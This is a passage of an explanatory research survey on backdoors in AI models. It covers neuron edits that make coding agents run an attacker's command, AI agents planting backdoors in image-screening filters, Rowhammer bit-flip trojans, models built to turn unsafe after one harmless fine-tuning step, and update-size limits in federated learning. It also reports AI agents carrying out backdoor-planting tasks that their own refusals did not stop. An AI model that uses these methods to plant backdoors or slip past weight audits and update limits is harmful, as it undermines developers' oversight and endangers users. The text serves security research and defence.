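Zeng and colleagues prove that, if a model always picks its highest-scoring token, some setting of the weights of P neurons in a layer will make it produce a command of P tokens under two conditions. The layer's inputs at the P positions must be linearly independent, meaning none is a linear combination of the others. It must also be possible to give each token in the command the highest score by shifting the layer's output in some direction.

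Keeping the benign outputs nearly unchanged also requires separability. For each position in the command, there must be a direction along which the layer's input at that position scores clearly positive, while the inputs at all other positions and in all the benign text score clearly negative.

Let κ be the average KL divergence on the benign text when the chosen neurons are switched off. If all the conditions hold, the edited model can produce the command while its average total variation distance from the original, on that same text, is at most

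√(κ/2) + ε

where ε is any positive number, however small. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality and covers the loss of the neurons' old function, while ε covers the side effects of their new one. With κ = 0.001, the first term is about 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. Note that κ describes switching the neurons off. The KL divergence between the finished model and the original is a separate quantity, which the researchers measured in their experiments.

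Larger weights make the gate sharper, which is why ε can be so small. In the earlier example, doubling the weights turns scores of 10 and −10 into 20 and −20. The open gate's output doubles to 20, while the closed gate's output shrinks from about −0.0005 to −0.00000004. The larger edit is therefore harder to notice in benign outputs, and a defender who judged edits only by those outputs would mistake the larger edit for the smaller one.

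The guarantee applies only to the benign text covered by the proof, and users will enter other text. The guarantee also assumes that the model adds the layer's output directly to its running internal state, which is not quite true of Google's Gemma, the third model in the study.

Separability is the hardest condition to check. Simple linear classifiers distinguished triggered contexts from others with more than 96% accuracy in all three models, which makes the condition plausible. But the classifiers' task was easier than meeting the condition, because their boundary didn't have to pass through the origin or separate the positions in the command, and a few errors were acceptable.

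The researchers prove that a command of seven tokens needs at least seven neurons, but only under a strong extra assumption about the vectors that every successful edit adds. Without that assumption, fewer neurons might be enough.

### How well the edits worked

The researchers tested the edits on recorded trajectories, which contain the messages, commands and results from an agent's work on a task. The implanted command only printed a harmless marker. They counted an attack as a success if the edited model predicted every token of the command, given the recorded context and the correct preceding tokens. The table covers triggers that appeared while the agent was working.

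| Model | Neurons edited | Trajectories used to fit the edit | Attack success rate | Benign KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0.018 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0.0024 |

None of the four edited models predicted the command on a trajectory without the trigger. For Nemotron, the KL figures and Pinsker's inequality imply that the average total variation distance is at most 0.095 with 23 trajectories and 0.033 with 2,405. The extra data therefore made the Nemotron edit less conspicuous, while in Qwen it mainly made the backdoor more reliable.

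That result used more data than the 23 trajectories, 7 with the trigger and 16 without. The researchers had already chosen the seven neurons using 1,608 trigger-free samples, and they used a separate validation set to pick the best of 18 versions of the edit. An attacker with only 23 trajectories would probably do worse.

Qwen's test was also harder than Nemotron's because it included an agent program absent from the data used to fit the edit. On validation data from familiar programs, the edit fitted on the full dataset succeeded 98% of the time.

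Zeng and colleagues also let the edited Nemotron models write freely, which is closer to real use. The success rate stayed at about 99% for both types of trigger. However, the model with the trigger from the table wrote the command in 0.14% of trigger-free trajectories, or about 3 out of 2,169. An owner who logs every command might notice that. So the main results showed no leakage partly because Zeng and colleagues tested the model with recorded text.

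Performance on ordinary tasks fell slightly. The unedited Qwen model solved 61.7% of the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition, and the two edited versions solved 57.5% and 60.4%. On a benchmark of 88 command-line tasks, the original completed 41 and each edited version completed 37. Each model attempted each task only once, so the difference of four tasks could be due to chance.

Exact output is harder to get when one edit has to work with several agent programs, because each uses its own command format. The researchers edited 60 neurons in Qwen and fitted the edit on 15 formats. The model predicted the complete action, including the surrounding punctuation, in 26% and 75% of cases with two familiar programs and 40% with an unfamiliar one. In 88 of the 96 failures with the lowest-scoring program, the command was right and the error was elsewhere in the format, but a program that rejects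 the format won't run the command.

An older defense deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean data and then fine-tunes the model. The edited neurons are natural candidates for deletion, but Zeng and colleagues do not establish whether the defense would remove the backdoor.

### Why a short command gives wide control

The number of edited neurons limits how much text the backdoor can write. This matters little if the text is a command, because a few tokens can make a computer download and run a script of any length, as in the pretraining attack of Hu and colleagues. The script has the agent's permissions, so it can read and change the files the agent can access, copy passwords and cloud keys, and send them over the network.

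The same seven neurons would do very little in a chatbot without tools, which would just print an odd line of text. In an agent that asks for approval before running anything, they would produce a request that a person could refuse. The possible harm thus depends on what the agent is allowed to do, and the size of the edit is almost no help in predicting it. Zeng and colleagues therefore advise users to keep credentials and production systems out of an agent's reach unless it needs them, and to require approval for consequential actions.

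In February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, discovered the core idea, that dormant neurons can be edited individually and chained to write several tokens. Zeng and colleagues call it an autonomous discovery, though they had directed the agent to work on this kind of problem. They reported the discovery to security teams at Microsoft and elsewhere and spent the following months developing the theory, testing the method on more models and working on defenses, including detectors that find many of these edits in the weights.

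### Backdoors that AI agents write themselves

Later in 2026, *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues) used AI agents to carry out the whole attack through weight-space programming, in which a language model inspects another model's weights, works out what they do and edits them directly. Other researchers had used this method to improve small models and, in some cases, to plant backdoors in text models. *TrojanMaxxing* applied it to vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text.

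Each agent worked in a sealed environment without internet access. It could experiment on a small set of images, and a separate server scored its edited models on images the agent could not see. The instructions prohibited any training and limited how often the agent could run the target model. The agent had to design both the edit to the model and the trigger, a barely visible change to an image.

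Three of the target models screen images for unsafe content, and the backdoor made them rate any image containing the trigger as safe. The other two answer questions about documents, and the backdoor made them give a fixed wrong answer. The researchers tested each edited model on three benchmarks.

| Target model | Agent | Weights edited | Share of all weights | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
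| LlavaGuard, image screening | Opus 5.5 | 23,757 | 0.003% | 93% to 98% |
| LlavaGuard, image screening | Mythos 5.2 | run stopped | – | – |
| QwenGuard, image screening | Opus 5.5 | 712,463 | 0.019% | 98% or more |
| QwenGuard, image screening | Mythos 5.2 | 859,668 | 0.023% | 98% or more |
| ShieldGemma 2, image screening | Opus 5.5 | 632,831 | 0.015% | 98% or more |
| ShieldGemma 2, image screening | Mythos 5.2 | 13,829 | 0.0003% | 98% or more |
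| PaliGemma, documents | Opus 5.5 | 404,113 | 0.014% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL, documents | Opus 5.5 | 57,447 | 0.003% | 78% to 100% |

Anthropic's safety filter stopped one of the eight runs, in which Mythos 5.2 was supposed to edit LlavaGuard, after 30 minutes and before the agent had run the target model. The seven completed runs cost between about $10 and $29 each, and those on the screening models took one to two and a half hours each. Someone with no knowledge of model editing could afford that, so the main barrier left is the agent's own refusal, which did not prevent seven of the eight runs.

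The backdoors barely affected performance on clean inputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores changed by at most 0.02 for the screening models and by about 0.002 or less for the document models. These small changes are weak evidence of preserved performance on one screening benchmark, where the unedited models scored only about 0.5, and stronger evidence on another, where they scored about 0.8.

The lowest success rate, 78%, came from Qwen2-VL on a set of scanned receipts. The trigger worked on every receipt of ordinary shape but on only 55% of the long, narrow ones. On the rest of those, the model gave a garbled version of the attacker's answer instead of the correct one. The screening backdoors succeeded at least 95% of the time, even under moderation policies that the agents had not seen.

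The two ShieldGemma edits show that the number of edited weights is a poor guide to how well a backdoor works. Both backdoors worked almost perfectly, but Mythos edited about 46 times fewer weights than Opus. Opus changed the final layer so that triggered images pushed the answer toward "safe". Mythos changed the part of the model that processes images, so that a triggered image looked blank and gray to the rest of the model, which correctly rates blank images as safe.

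Storing the edited models with 8 or 4 bits per weight was not a reliable defense, because it either left the backdoor working or ruined ordinary answers. The unedited models still worked at the same precision, so the damage must have come from the edits, probably because some edited weights were unusually large. Suppose an 8-bit format divides the range from zero to the largest weight in a group into 127 steps. If an edit raises the largest weight from 0.1 to 50, each step grows from about 0.0008 to about 0.4, and an ordinary weight of 0.02 rounds to zero. An AI auditor that inspected the weights did find unusually large norms in a few layers of the edited models.

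### Flipping bits in a running model

Attackers can also change a model after its owner has checked and loaded it. A running model's weights are in memory chips, which store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory over and over, which disturbs the charge in neighboring rows until some bits flip. The attacker only needs to run a program on the same machine as the model, and doesn't need physical access.

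The model's file on disk stays the same, so inspecting it does not reveal the change. A limit on each update does not help either, because nobody submits an update for the owner to measure.

Targeted Bit Trojan (2020) was the first attack to plant a backdoor by flipping bits. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this attack needed 84 bit flips in a small image classifier and that ProFlip reduced the number to 12 in 2021. OneFlip, presented in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), needs only one. On average across four image datasets, it succeeded on 99.6% of images containing the trigger and reduced accuracy on clean images by 0.06%.

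A single bit can matter so much because of how computers store numbers. In the usual 32-bit format, as *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) explains, one bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent and 23 give the mantissa, which holds the finer digits. The value is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + mantissa)

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a weight of 0.75, whose stored exponent is 126.

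| Flipped bit | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| the sign | −0.75 |
| one of the higher mantissa bits | 0.875 |
| the lowest exponent bit | 1.5 |
| the highest exponent bit | 2.5 × 10³⁸ |

The highest exponent bit is worth 128, so flipping it raises the exponent from 126 to 254 and multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. This is the smallest possible change to a model in number of bits, but its norm is larger than that of any change an ordinary training run could produce.

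OneFlip found that flipping this bit makes the model fail entirely, so the flip is also useless as a backdoor. Mantissa bits change the weight too little. OneFlip therefore flips one of the lower exponent bits, which can turn a weight of 0.75 into 1.5.

The attack also depends heavily on the trigger. In the researchers' illustration, the flip raises a weight from 0.75 to 1.5. This weight multiplies the output of a neuron that is normally about 0.1, so the flip alone adds only 0.075 to a class's score. The trigger raises the neuron's output to 10, and the weight then contributes 15 to the score, compared with 7.5 without the flip. The attacker therefore has to compute a trigger that suits the flipped weight, whereas BadEdit's attacker can choose any trigger.

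Image classifiers often store weights as 8-bit integers instead. A single flip can then move a weight by at most 128 steps out of a range of 256, so the very large changes possible in the 32-bit format cannot happen. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* still presents a one-bit backdoor for models in such compressed formats. These results don't show that one bit is enough to make a language model write an exact command. OneFlip was tested only on image classifiers, where the attacker needs to change just one label, and *BridgeHammer* (2026) reports its result only for some models.

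### Why one bit is harder than it sounds

An attacker who knows which bit to flip still needs a memory cell that can be flipped. Roy and colleagues cite a figure of 0.05% for the share of vulnerable cells. The positions of these cells differ from chip to chip, even among chips of the same model, and each tends to flip in only one direction.

Computers place data in memory in pages, usually of 4 kilobytes, or 32,768 bits. If 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, an average page has about 16 of them. If these are scattered at random, a particular bit lines up with a vulnerable cell in one page out of 2,000, so an attacker with some control over where the model's data goes has a fair chance of finding a match. Two particular bits in the same page both line up in only one page out of 4 million, or one in about 16 gigabytes of memory. The cells must also flip in the right direction, which makes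 both searches longer. Reducing the number of flips from 12 to one therefore makes far more than a twelvefold difference, and for the same reason Roy and colleagues consider the two early attacks impossible to carry out with Rowhammer.

Hammering a row also flips vulnerable cells that the attacker did not want to change. Suppose eight unwanted flips land at random in a page of 32-bit weights. The chance that at least one hits the highest exponent bit of some weight is 1 − (31/32)⁸, or about 22%, and one such hit can wreck the model. An attack that works on one chip may therefore fail on another. Roy and colleagues argue that earlier success rates usually reflect one favorable outcome on one device.

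ROBBIN instead starts from a map of the bit flips that a particular chip produces and accounts for the unwanted ones. On three memory chips and two small image classifiers, it achieved a success rate close to 90% while keeping accuracy above 83%. Its backdoor is less impressive than OneFlip's but probably more realistic. Classifiers of this kind usually score 90% or more on the dataset used, so an owner who kept testing the running model could notice the drop.

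The attack is also hard to carry out because the attacker must know the model's weights, run a program on the same machine, map its memory in advance and influence where the model's data is placed. Roy and colleagues argue that these conditions are realistic for cloud services that run the same public model on the same hardware for a long time. Error-correcting memory makes Rowhammer harder, but consumer machines rarely have it.

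### The number of weights and the size of the change

The 4,096-by-4,096 matrix from the previous section makes these changes easy to compare. Most of its weights are around 0.02 in size, and for this comparison one is 0.75.

| Change | Weights changed | Largest single change | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the lowest mantissa bit of every weight | 16.8 million | under 0.0000001 | about 0.00001 |
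| Move every weight by 0.002 | 16.8 million | 0.002 | 8.2 |
| Turn 0.75 into 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Turn 0.75 into 2.5 × 10³⁸ | 1 | 2.5 × 10³⁸ | 2.5 × 10³⁸ |

A rule that allowed only a few weights to change would reject the harmless flipping of every weight's lowest bit but accept the flip that destroys the model. A limit of 1 on the norm of the change would handle both cases correctly, but it would accept a change from 0.75 to 1.5, the kind OneFlip uses. A cap of 0.01 on the change to each weight would reject that, but it would accept an update that moves every weight by 0.002. Experiments by Garg and colleagues showed that small changes spread over many weights can also implant a backdoor.

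A limit on an update's norm that leaves room for ordinary training also allows large changes to a few neurons. Moving each of a model's 8 billion weights by 0.0001 gives an update with a norm of √(8 billion) × 0.0001, or about 8.9. With the same norm, an attacker could move each of the 86,016 weights in seven neurons by 0.03, which is more than the typical size of a weight in the example. That is enough to replace all seven neurons with new ones of ordinary size, although some Lazarus edits use unusually large output weights and would need a larger norm. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing each neuron in a model with its counterpart in the declared original, because their edit changes a few weight vectors a lot, while fine-tuning changes many weights a little.

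## Models that turn harmful after one ordinary training step

Limiting the norm of an update, or the number of weights it changes, restricts how far a model can move from its starting point. This keeps the model safe only if every model within that limit is safe, and testing the starting model may reveal nothing about the others. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (ICML 2026), Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues prove that two models can give identical outputs on every input and still react very differently to the same harmless training step. They also built language models that passed ordinary safety tests but failed them after one such step.

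### Equal outputs, different gradients

Suppose a model has only two weights and multiplies its input x by the first, w₁, and then by the second, w₂, so that f(x) = w₂ × w₁ × x. Both weights are 1 in a balanced version of this model, while an unbalanced version has w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 10. Both versions return their input unchanged, so no set of test inputs can distinguish them.

Now train both on one example with input 1 and target 0.8. Each model answers 1, so each has an error of 0.2. With the squared loss ½(f(x) − y)², where y is the target, the gradient for w₁ is error × w₂ × x, and the gradient for w₂ is error × w₁ × x. A large second weight therefore produces a large change in the first. With a step size of 0.1, the results are:

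| | Balanced model | Unbalanced model |
|---|---|---|
| First weight | 1 → 0.98 | 0.1 → −0.1 |
| Second weight | 1 → 0.98 | 10 → 9.998 |
| Output for input 1 | 1 → 0.9604 | 1 → −0.9998 |
| Norm of the update | 0.028 | 0.2 |
| Norm of the update as a share of the weights' norm | 2% | 2% |

The balanced model moves a little toward the target. The unbalanced model overshoots so far that its output changes sign, which would turn a refusal into compliance if the sign determined which one the model produced. A limit of 0.1 on the update's norm would catch the unbalanced model's update, but a limit relative to the norm of the weights would not, because each update is 2% of its model's weight norm.

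Researchers have known for a decade that two networks with identical outputs can compute very different functions after one training update. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015), in *Path-SGD*, gave an example using networks of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves such a network's outputs unchanged, and the two networks in the example differed only by this kind of rescaling. The researchers were concerned that unbalanced networks train badly, and they proposed a training rule that the rescaling doesn't affect. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that in networks without normalization layers, of any depth and trained on any data, rescaling changes how fast a unit's incoming weights learn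 relative to its outgoing ones.

### Steering the step toward a chosen output

The unbalanced model goes too far in the direction that the training example asked for. An attacker would want a particular wrong output, on an input that has nothing to do with the training data. To get it, Bakman and colleagues take two linear layers at the end of a network, with matrices W₁ and W₂, and insert an invertible matrix A and its inverse between them:

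W₂W₁x = (W₂A)(A⁻¹W₁)x

A and its inverse cancel, so every output stays the same. The gradients do not. After one step of size η, the output for an input x₀ is

f⁺(x₀) = f(x₀) − η(x̄ · x₀)(W₂SW₂ᵀ) − η(W₁x̄)ᵀS⁻¹(W₁x₀) + c

Here S is AAᵀ, x̄ is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the model's error on it, and c is a small term that does not depend on A. In the two-weight example, A is 10 and S is 100, so the formula gives 1 − 2 − 0.0002 + 0.0004 = −0.9998, as in the table. The original output f(x₀) does not depend on S, so an attacker can choose S purely for its effect after the step. If the hidden layer has at least two units, the attacker can produce any target output by choosing a suitable S.

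Both versions produce the same outputs, so they get the same result on any black-box test, which looks only at outputs. If one version stays safe after the training step and the other does not, no black-box test can certify that a model will stay safe, even with unlimited questions. The proof works for any step size above zero, since a smaller step only requires a more extreme A.

The theorem covers only plain gradient descent on a squared loss, in a model that outputs a single number and whose other layers are frozen. Bakman and colleagues say the argument extends to a broader class of losses. The model must also make some error on the training data, and x̄ and x₀ must not be orthogonal or produce parallel vectors in the hidden layer, but these conditions usually hold.

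Other restrictions matter more in practice. The right A depends on the training batch and the step size, so the theorem gives a different fragile twin for each update, not a single twin that fails under all of them. A developer who noticed two linear layers in a row could erase the difference by multiplying them into a single matrix. Nonlinear functions between layers usually prevent this, but they also restrict which matrices an attacker can insert without changing the outputs.

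Developers usually train language models with optimizers such as Adam, which even out the size of the changes across weights. If the first step moved every weight in the example down by 0.02, the balanced model would end at 0.96 and the unbalanced one at 0.80. They would still differ, but far less than under plain gradient descent.

A second theorem by Bakman and colleagues shows that one training step can make a model produce up to h − 1 forbidden outputs, where h is the number of units in the hidden layer. A layer of 4,096 units therefore allows 4,095. Each forbidden pair of an input and an output adds one linear equation that the attacker has to satisfy, and a wider layer provides more unknowns to satisfy them with. The capacity grows linearly with the layer's width, provided that the inputs are different enough inside the network, which requires the number of features entering the layer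 to grow as well. These are exact pairs, so 4,095 of them amount to much less than 4,095 general habits such as helping with crimes.

### Language models that fail after one step

Instead of using the matrix construction for language models, Bakman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct toward two goals at once: good behavior with the current weights and bad behavior after a simulated training step. The simulated step used 32 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and answers. They then tested the models before and after a real training step.

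For safety, the researchers gave the models harmful requests, and a separate model judged whether each answer was safe. For honesty, they asked trivia questions and counted correct answers, since the fragile models had learned to lie after the training step. For privacy, they asked about fictional authors whose details the model was supposed to have forgotten.

| Test | Original Llama | Fragile Llama | Fragile Mistral |
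|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, safe answers | 97.5% → 97.3% | 95.4% → 8.5% | 94.8% → 4.4% |
| HarmfulQA, safe answers | 96.6% → 96.5% | 94.7% → 42.7% | 97.5% → 46.0% |
| Aegis2.0, safe answers | 97.0% → 97.0% | 92.9% → 54.3% | 95.4% → 54.2% |
| TriviaQA, correct answers | 58.8% → 58.2% | 54.9% → 6.2% | 61.4% → 12.6% |
| Natural Questions, correct answers | 49.0% → 48.8% | 46.9% → 13.4% | 38.5% → 19.0% |
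| Forgotten details, leakage score from 0 to 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

Before the training step, the fragile Mistral looked safer on AdvBench than the original, which scored 85.2%, so a customer choosing between the two by that test would have picked the fragile model.

More training did not quickly repair the damage. The fragile Llama responded safely to 18.5% of AdvBench requests after 200 steps on the same examples, and to 31.7% after 200 steps on other Alpaca examples.

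The kind of data mattered more. A step on other Alpaca examples had nearly the same effect as the original step, and a step on Dolly, another instruction dataset, triggered most of the failures. A step on school mathematics problems did very little, leaving the fragile Llama safe on 92.3% of AdvBench requests. But mathematics problems did trigger harmful behavior in models built for a step ten times larger, where the average harmfulness of Llama's answers rose from 1.03 to 4.85 on a scale from 1 to 5.

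The method failed when the researchers built models for a step ten times smaller. Those models were already unsafe on about half of AdvBench before the step, and the step changed little. This suggests that small steps are harder to exploit, but one method's failure is weak evidence, and the theorem sets no minimum step size. A small step size also doesn't guarantee a small update, because the norm of the update is the step size times the norm of the gradient, which may be unusually large in a fragile model. The paper reports step sizes but not update norms, so it is unclear whether a limit on the norm would have blocked these updates.

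Bakman and colleagues tested the capacity theorem by training low-rank adapters on the Llama model to hide random token sequences. A sequence counted as hidden if the model gave it a probability of at most 0.1 before the step and at least 0.9 afterward. The maximum number of sequences an adapter could hide grew roughly linearly with its rank, from 2 to 16. They conclude that larger models can hide more, but the experiment varied the adapter's rank within one model of 3 billion weights, so it supports that conclusion only indirectly.

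### What an update limit takes for granted

The 32 Alpaca examples contained nothing harmful, and the developer who trained on them would have done nothing wrong. The attacker had already planted the harmful policy, as with the backdoors that compression activates. The models in *Sleeper Agents* also carried a harmful policy from the start, but the right input could trigger it, whereas no input can trigger the policy in the theorem's models until their weights change.

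The two-weight example shows why no fixed limit on update size solves this problem. Three versions of the model give the same outputs, but turning the output from 1 to −1 takes a weight change with a norm of at least √3, or about 1.73, in the balanced version, about 0.2 in the unbalanced one, and only about 0.002 in the one with weights of 0.001 and 1,000. In the lower bound that Evans and Tanner proved, this rescaling leaves the margin unchanged but raises the Lipschitz constant, so the safe update size shrinks. A developer cannot choose a safe limit from the model's answers alone. A per-update limit depends on a trustworthy starting model, because an attacker who prepared the model can put the harmful version within any limit the developer picks.

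*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends testing a model again after every update. This would have exposed the fragile models, which misbehaved on ordinary test questions after the step. It would be less reliable if the update activated a backdoor. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built models of up to 3 billion weights that start misbehaving when a user fine-tunes them. In one variant, the fine-tuned model inserts the planted content only if the prompt contains a keyword, so tests without the keyword would miss it.

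Gloaguen and colleagues studied full fine-tuning runs, which are closer to ordinary practice than a single step. Their altered 3B Llama complied with 3.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 55.5% to 94.7% after 2,000 steps, depending on which of four ordinary datasets was used. The unaltered model's compliance rate also rose, from 4.4% to between 11.0% and 42.7%, so the tampering accounts for only part of the increase.

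The attack's success depends strongly on the user's fine-tuning choices, although the paper calls it robust to them. In one test, a 1B model was meant to insert a brand name into its answers. It did so 43.6% of the time after fine-tuning on medical questions with the default settings, but at most 4.8% of the time with three other learning rates and 8.8% with a low-rank adapter. An attacker who publishes a model for thousands of strangers to fine-tune can tolerate many failures, but one targeting a particular developer would need to know much more about how that developer trains.

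### Whether it happens without an attacker

All these models are fragile because someone trained them to be. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that such behavior commonly emerges in standard training, and they leave the question open. In *LLM Misalignment Can be One Gradient Step Away*, a forum post about the work, one of the researchers calls it unlikely. As with *Sleeper Agents*, the deliberate training is a reason not to treat the results as a forecast for ordinary models, but it does not reduce the risk of downloading a tampered one.

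Another objection is that the altered language models are not identical to the originals, so a thorough enough test might find a difference. Bakman and colleagues concede this in principle, but reply that an attacker can add any known test to the examples on which the model must behave well, and that large models have enough capacity to memorize them. This works against public benchmarks but not against questions the attacker has never seen. The fragile models did pass safety tests that the researchers had kept out of training, but no one has measured the attacker's advantage over a determined tester who uses private tests.

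The post also suggests relying more on external safeguards, such as separate models that filter answers, because these do not change when the main model does. A commenter doubted that such safeguards would work against far more capable systems. The reply was that those systems could indeed fool the safeguards more easily, but that today's filters are still quite powerful.

Milder failures happen to models that nobody has tampered with. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, repeated over 25 steps. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Its score on a broad knowledge test also fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, so an owner would probably notice the damage. In related experiments, ten safety examples were enough to restore refusals.

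This kind of erosion seems to build up over many steps. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under certain assumptions about the shape of the loss, even a model that meets its safety goals perfectly can be damaged this way, because harmless fine-tuning still comes to change the weights in ways that damage safety. Early in training, the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies it by 16. The first step would therefore do almost no damage, unlike in a model built to turn harmful after one step.

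Restricting an update to low rank can slow the loss of refusals. When Guo and colleagues trained only a low-rank adapter on the 100 examples, the model answered 2.4% of harmful requests, fewer than before. With 5,000 examples and an adapter of the same rank, it answered 44.8%, even though nobody had prepared the starting model to turn harmful.

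## Limits on update size in federated learning and in EU law

Researchers in federated learning have long worried about harm that builds up over many small updates. Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stays with its owners. A company might use it to improve a phone keyboard's word suggestions without collecting what people type. Anyone who controls a participating phone can send in a manipulated update, so researchers have spent years testing limits on update size. EU law also classifies changes to AI models by size, but for a different purpose, and it measures size by the computation used to make the change.

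### How clipping works

In each round of federated training, the server sends the current model to a randomly chosen group of participants. Each participant trains it on their own data and sends back the resulting update. The server averages these updates and adds the average to the shared model.

Averaging weakens every individual contribution. If 100 people take part in a round, one person's update counts for a hundredth of the result. An attacker can cancel this out by multiplying the update by 100 before sending it, which in the simplest case replaces the shared model with the attacker's own version in a single round. The multiplication also gives the update an unusually large norm, and the clipping rule exploits this:

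clipped update = Δw / max(1, ‖Δw‖ / M)

Here Δw is the participant's update and M is the limit on its norm. With M = 3, the server leaves an update of norm 2 unchanged. It divides an update of norm 300 by 100, which reduces the norm to 3 and keeps the direction the same. When the server averages the updates of 100 participants, this one moves the model by 0.03 instead of 3.

A server could also reject every update above the limit, M. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the attacker knows M. Rejection makes no difference against such an attacker, who will send an update just within the limit.

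Some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined update, so the server cannot measure the norm of each participant's update. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) solves this by having each participant attach a cryptographic proof that their hidden update is within the limit.

### How small updates add up

Clipping limits how far an attacker can move the model in one round, but not the total over many rounds. If the server clips each participant's update to a maximum size M, one attacker among 100 equally weighted participants can move the model by at most M/100 per round. Over 1,000 rounds, that can add up to 10M.

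The attacker reaches this total only by taking part in every round and pushing in the same direction each time, and only if nobody else undoes the change. A thousand pushes of size M/100 in random directions would typically add up to only about 0.32M (√1,000 × M/100), because most of them cancel. Ordinary noise in training therefore accumulates much more slowly than a deliberate push.

An attacker would find it hard to take part in every round in a large network. Sun and colleagues mention phone networks with 10 million devices or more, from which the server picks perhaps 100 to 1,000 per round. If it picks 100 out of 10 million, it picks any given phone about once in 100,000 rounds, and an attacker would need to control 100,000 phones to average one per round.

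A developer who applies updates one at a time has neither of these protections. If one source supplies 1,000 updates, each with norm M, they can move the model by up to 1,000M. A limit on the total distance from a fixed starting model would prevent this, but changes from useful training also accumulate, so the limit would eventually block that training too.

### Early success against backdoors

Sun and colleagues tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with about 100 images from each. In each round, 30 participants trained a small five-layer network. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's sevens as ones and everyone else's sevens correctly. The trigger was those people's handwriting, with no pattern added to the images.

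One attacker took part in every round. The experiment compared three limits on update size at a stage when 90% of honest updates usually had a norm below 2.

| Limit M | Largest shift by the attacker per round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | backdoor stopped, almost no effect on normal accuracy |
| 5 | 0.17 | backdoor not stopped by clipping alone |
| 10 | 0.33 | backdoor not stopped |

With the limit at 5, adding a little random noise to the weights also weakened the backdoor without much harm to normal accuracy. The idea comes from differential privacy, which adds noise so that nobody can learn much about any one person's data from the model. Disrupting the attack took less noise than privacy usually requires.

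Even without any defense, the backdoor became less effective when attackers made up less than 1% of participants. It was also harder to plant when it had to cover more people's handwriting, partly because honest participants had correctly labeled examples of the same sevens and their updates kept correcting the model.

These results come from one small network and one dataset, and the gap between a limit that worked and one that failed was narrow. Sun and colleagues also warned that an attacker who could plan over several rounds might find a better strategy than the ones they tried.

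### Common inputs and rare inputs

Other researchers soon reported backdoors that survived such limits, particularly on rare inputs. Lycklama and colleagues tried to explain why the studies disagreed. They used the same digits and a second task, recognizing objects in photographs, with 100 participants, 40 of whom took part in each round.

For each task they chose a common target and a rare one. For the digits, the common target was an ordinary seven and the rare one was a seven written in the European style. For the photographs, the common target was a green car and the rare one an airplane in a particular airline's colors. They then compared an attacker who took part in one round with one who took part in every round. The table gives the results with a well-chosen limit.

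| Attack | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Common input, one round | stopped | stopped |
| Rare input, one round | stopped | stopped |
| Common input, every round | success below 10% throughout | success below 10% throughout |
| Rare input, every round | 50% success after 75 rounds | 50% success after 500 rounds |

Without a limit on update size, a single training round was enough to plant a backdoor in either task. So the studies reached different conclusions largely because they tested different targets.

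The slow attacks on rare inputs work by accumulating small changes over many rounds. In the digit experiments, the limit on update size varied between 0.24 and 0.86 during training. If the server weighted all 30 participants equally, the attacker could shift the model by at most 0.86/30, or about 0.03, in any round. Over 75 rounds, these shifts could add up to about 2.2, more than twice the largest single update the server would have accepted.

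A simple calculation suggests why common inputs are safer. Suppose that in each round the attacker adds M/100 to the shift, while honest participants undo a fixed share of the shift so far. The shift stops growing once the amount undone equals the amount added. If many participants have examples of the target and together undo 10% per round, the shift never exceeds M/10. If the target is so rare that they undo only 0.1%, the shift reaches about 6.3M after 1,000 rounds and can eventually approach 10M. Real training is more complicated, but the experiments showed the same pattern. When Lycklama and colleagues removed the limit and let the attacker act only once, honest training erased the backdoor on common inputs within a few rounds, while the backdoor on European-style sevens lasted at least 200 rounds.

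Backdoors with rare triggers should behave like backdoors that target rare inputs. Lycklama and colleagues tested this by adding an artificial pattern to the common targets. The attack's success rate rose by more than 85 percentage points for the digits and more than 25 for the photographs. A limit on update size that blocks attacks on ordinary sevens may therefore fail when the sevens have a mark in the corner.

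More attackers also weaken the defense, even for common inputs. With the digits, the backdoor almost never worked when 2 of the 30 participants in a round were attackers, but it worked more than half the time when 8 were. With the photographs, it took 20 attackers out of 40 participants for the backdoor to work more than half the time.

Lycklama and colleagues still recommend limits on update size. An attacker who controls one phone will probably be selected for a training round at some point, and without a limit, one round may be enough to implant the hidden policy. To be selected in round after round, the attacker would need to control more than 1% of all participants, which in a large network means hundreds of thousands of devices. This is a good argument for limits in phone networks, but a much weaker one for a group of ten hospitals that all take part in every round.

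### What a tighter limit costs

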